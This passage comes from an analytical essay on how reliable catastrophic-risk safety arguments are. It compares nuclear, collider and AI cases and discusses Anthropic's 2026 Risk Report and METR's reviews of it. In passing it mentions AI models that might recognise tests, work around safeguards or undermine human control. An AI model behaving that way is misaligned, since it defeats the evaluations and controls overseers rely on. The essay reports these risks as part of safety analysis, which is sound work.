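The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit. It would be almost the same even if the report's risk estimate were one in a trillion, or zero. To meet the limit, the developer would have to make the argument at least ten times more reliable or make harm less likely if the argument fails.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make mistakes even when they know that lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the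 fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The collider reviews had the same weakness. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a later conference spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which requires more certainty than anyone can have in an argument.

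The safety case for RHIC did contain a flaw. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument from Earth's survival ignored a selection effect, namely that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. Because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, the formula must include the chance of harm if the argument is flawed.

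If a report claims a risk of 10⁻⁹, a mistake could mean that the true risk is far higher, but the true risk can't be more than 10⁻⁹ lower. With a claimed risk of 50%, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher.

The best remedy is a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider took roughly this approach. Physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out, and that stable, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

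The hardest number to estimate is the chance of harm if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this chance was for the collider. For an AI system, it depends on what else would prevent harm. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance is low even if the argument about its motives is wrong. If the model is capable enough, and that argument was the main reason for trusting it, the chance could be well above 1 in 100.

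### HSE's factor of ten

HSE had to allow for what its calculations left out, above all human error. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the signals and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment. Mistakes like these are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate reliably for a particular design.

In 1988, HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about one in a million a year. It then allowed for factors it couldn't quantify and gave a range between one in a million and one in 100,000. In 1992, it concluded that good design could keep the effect of human factors to less than a tenfold increase in the probability of a large release.

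Multiplying a calculated risk of one in a million by ten, to allow for overlooked risks, gives 1 in 100,000, the same total as in the example above. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, multiplying by ten gives only 1 in 100 million, while the formula still gives 1 in 100,000. Anyone who uses a multiplier is assuming that the overlooked risks shrink whenever engineers reduce the ones they have modelled.

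HSE had some reason to assume this about reactors. Emergency cooling works whether or not anyone foresaw the cause of the overheating. Reactor faults also tend to develop slowly, and in modern designs the automatic systems need no human help for the first half hour after a shutdown. AI safeguards don't overlap as reliably. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons doesn't stop a model from breaking into a computer network. A capable model might also work around its safeguards, which a reactor fault can't do.

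HSE was more cautious about software. In 1992 it said that the lowest failure rate anyone could justifiably claim for a safety-critical program was about one failure in every 10,000 times the program was needed. A program has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires, but the specification may leave out something important. HSE therefore insisted that a computerised shutdown system have a simpler, hardwired backup.

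### Proving that an AI is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell and Tegmark, want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide mathematical guarantees. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

- a **world model**, which predicts what each of the AI's possible outputs would do
- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't

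For an AI that designs medicines, the specification might limit how toxic a molecule can be, and the world model would predict each molecule's effect on the body. The verifier would then use those predictions to check whether the AI's designs stay within the limit.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for possible errors in the model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is a day and ε is one in a million. The chance that the guarantee fails within a year could be as high as 1 in 2,700. To keep that chance below one in a million, the model's chance of being wrong on any given day would have to be less than 1 in 365 million. An error in the model would not necessarily lead to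 harm, but the proof could no longer rule harm out.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead proving that the AI is safe across a range of human behaviour. For a driverless car, the proof might cover a pedestrian who stops, walks or runs. Fewer actions will pass this test, however. Almost any advice from a chatbot could hurt somebody who used it badly enough, and "harmful advice" is very hard to define formally.

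Proponents of using a world model to verify AI safety reply to sceptics that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build one, since critics can then challenge particular assumptions. But it doesn't show that the remaining chance of error would be anywhere near as low as one in a million.

Better theory can still greatly reduce failures. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Even a rate of 0.4% per decade is about 1 in 2,500 a year, or 400 times one in a million.

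Engineers already have guarantees of this kind for narrow systems, such as aircraft controllers and robots that avoid collisions. General-purpose AI is far from having them. In September, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were no settled methods even for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

### What companies can show now

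Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed safety arguments from any AI company, and it states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. It says Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment (harmful aims that the developers didn't intend) across most situations. If they did have it, the report says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

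To compare this with a numerical limit, we can use invented numbers. Suppose that "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, that 1 in 10 such models would attempt something catastrophic, and that safeguards would stop 60% of the attempts. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500, which is 400 times one in a million. To reach one in a million with the other two numbers unchanged, "very unlikely" would have to mean 1 in 40,000, and few people use the phrase for odds that low.

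Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Ord and colleagues recommend this strategy, but it works only if the arguments can't all fail for the same reason. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all four would be wrong one time in 10,000. If there were also a 1 in 50 chance of a shared mistake that undermined all of them, the chance of all four being wrong would be at least 1 in 50. One possible shared mistake, which Anthropic itself lists, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could undermine the test results for both current and earlier models.

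METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

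In terms of the formula, the reviewers had little confidence in the argument itself and relied on a low chance of harm if it was flawed. That kind of safety disappears as models improve. The review was also limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company removed nothing.

Anthropic's safety arguments have contained mistakes before. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in the automated filters that help prevent chemical and biological misuse, so its earlier assessment had assumed protection that was partly missing. The commentary also notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Because these ratings have no numbers attached, nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimated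 risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

More access doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

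*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from ordinary engineering only in degree. The engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers often have to use rough, disputed estimates from experts. This is a good reason not to ignore AI risk until somebody can measure it, but rough estimates are much better at showing that a system exceeds a strict limit than that it meets one. Suppose estimates of the annual chance of catastrophe can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If an expert estimates 1 in 100, the true risk could be as low as 1 in 100,000, which is still ten times a limit of one in a million. But the true risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000 for a system whose developer estimates one in a million.
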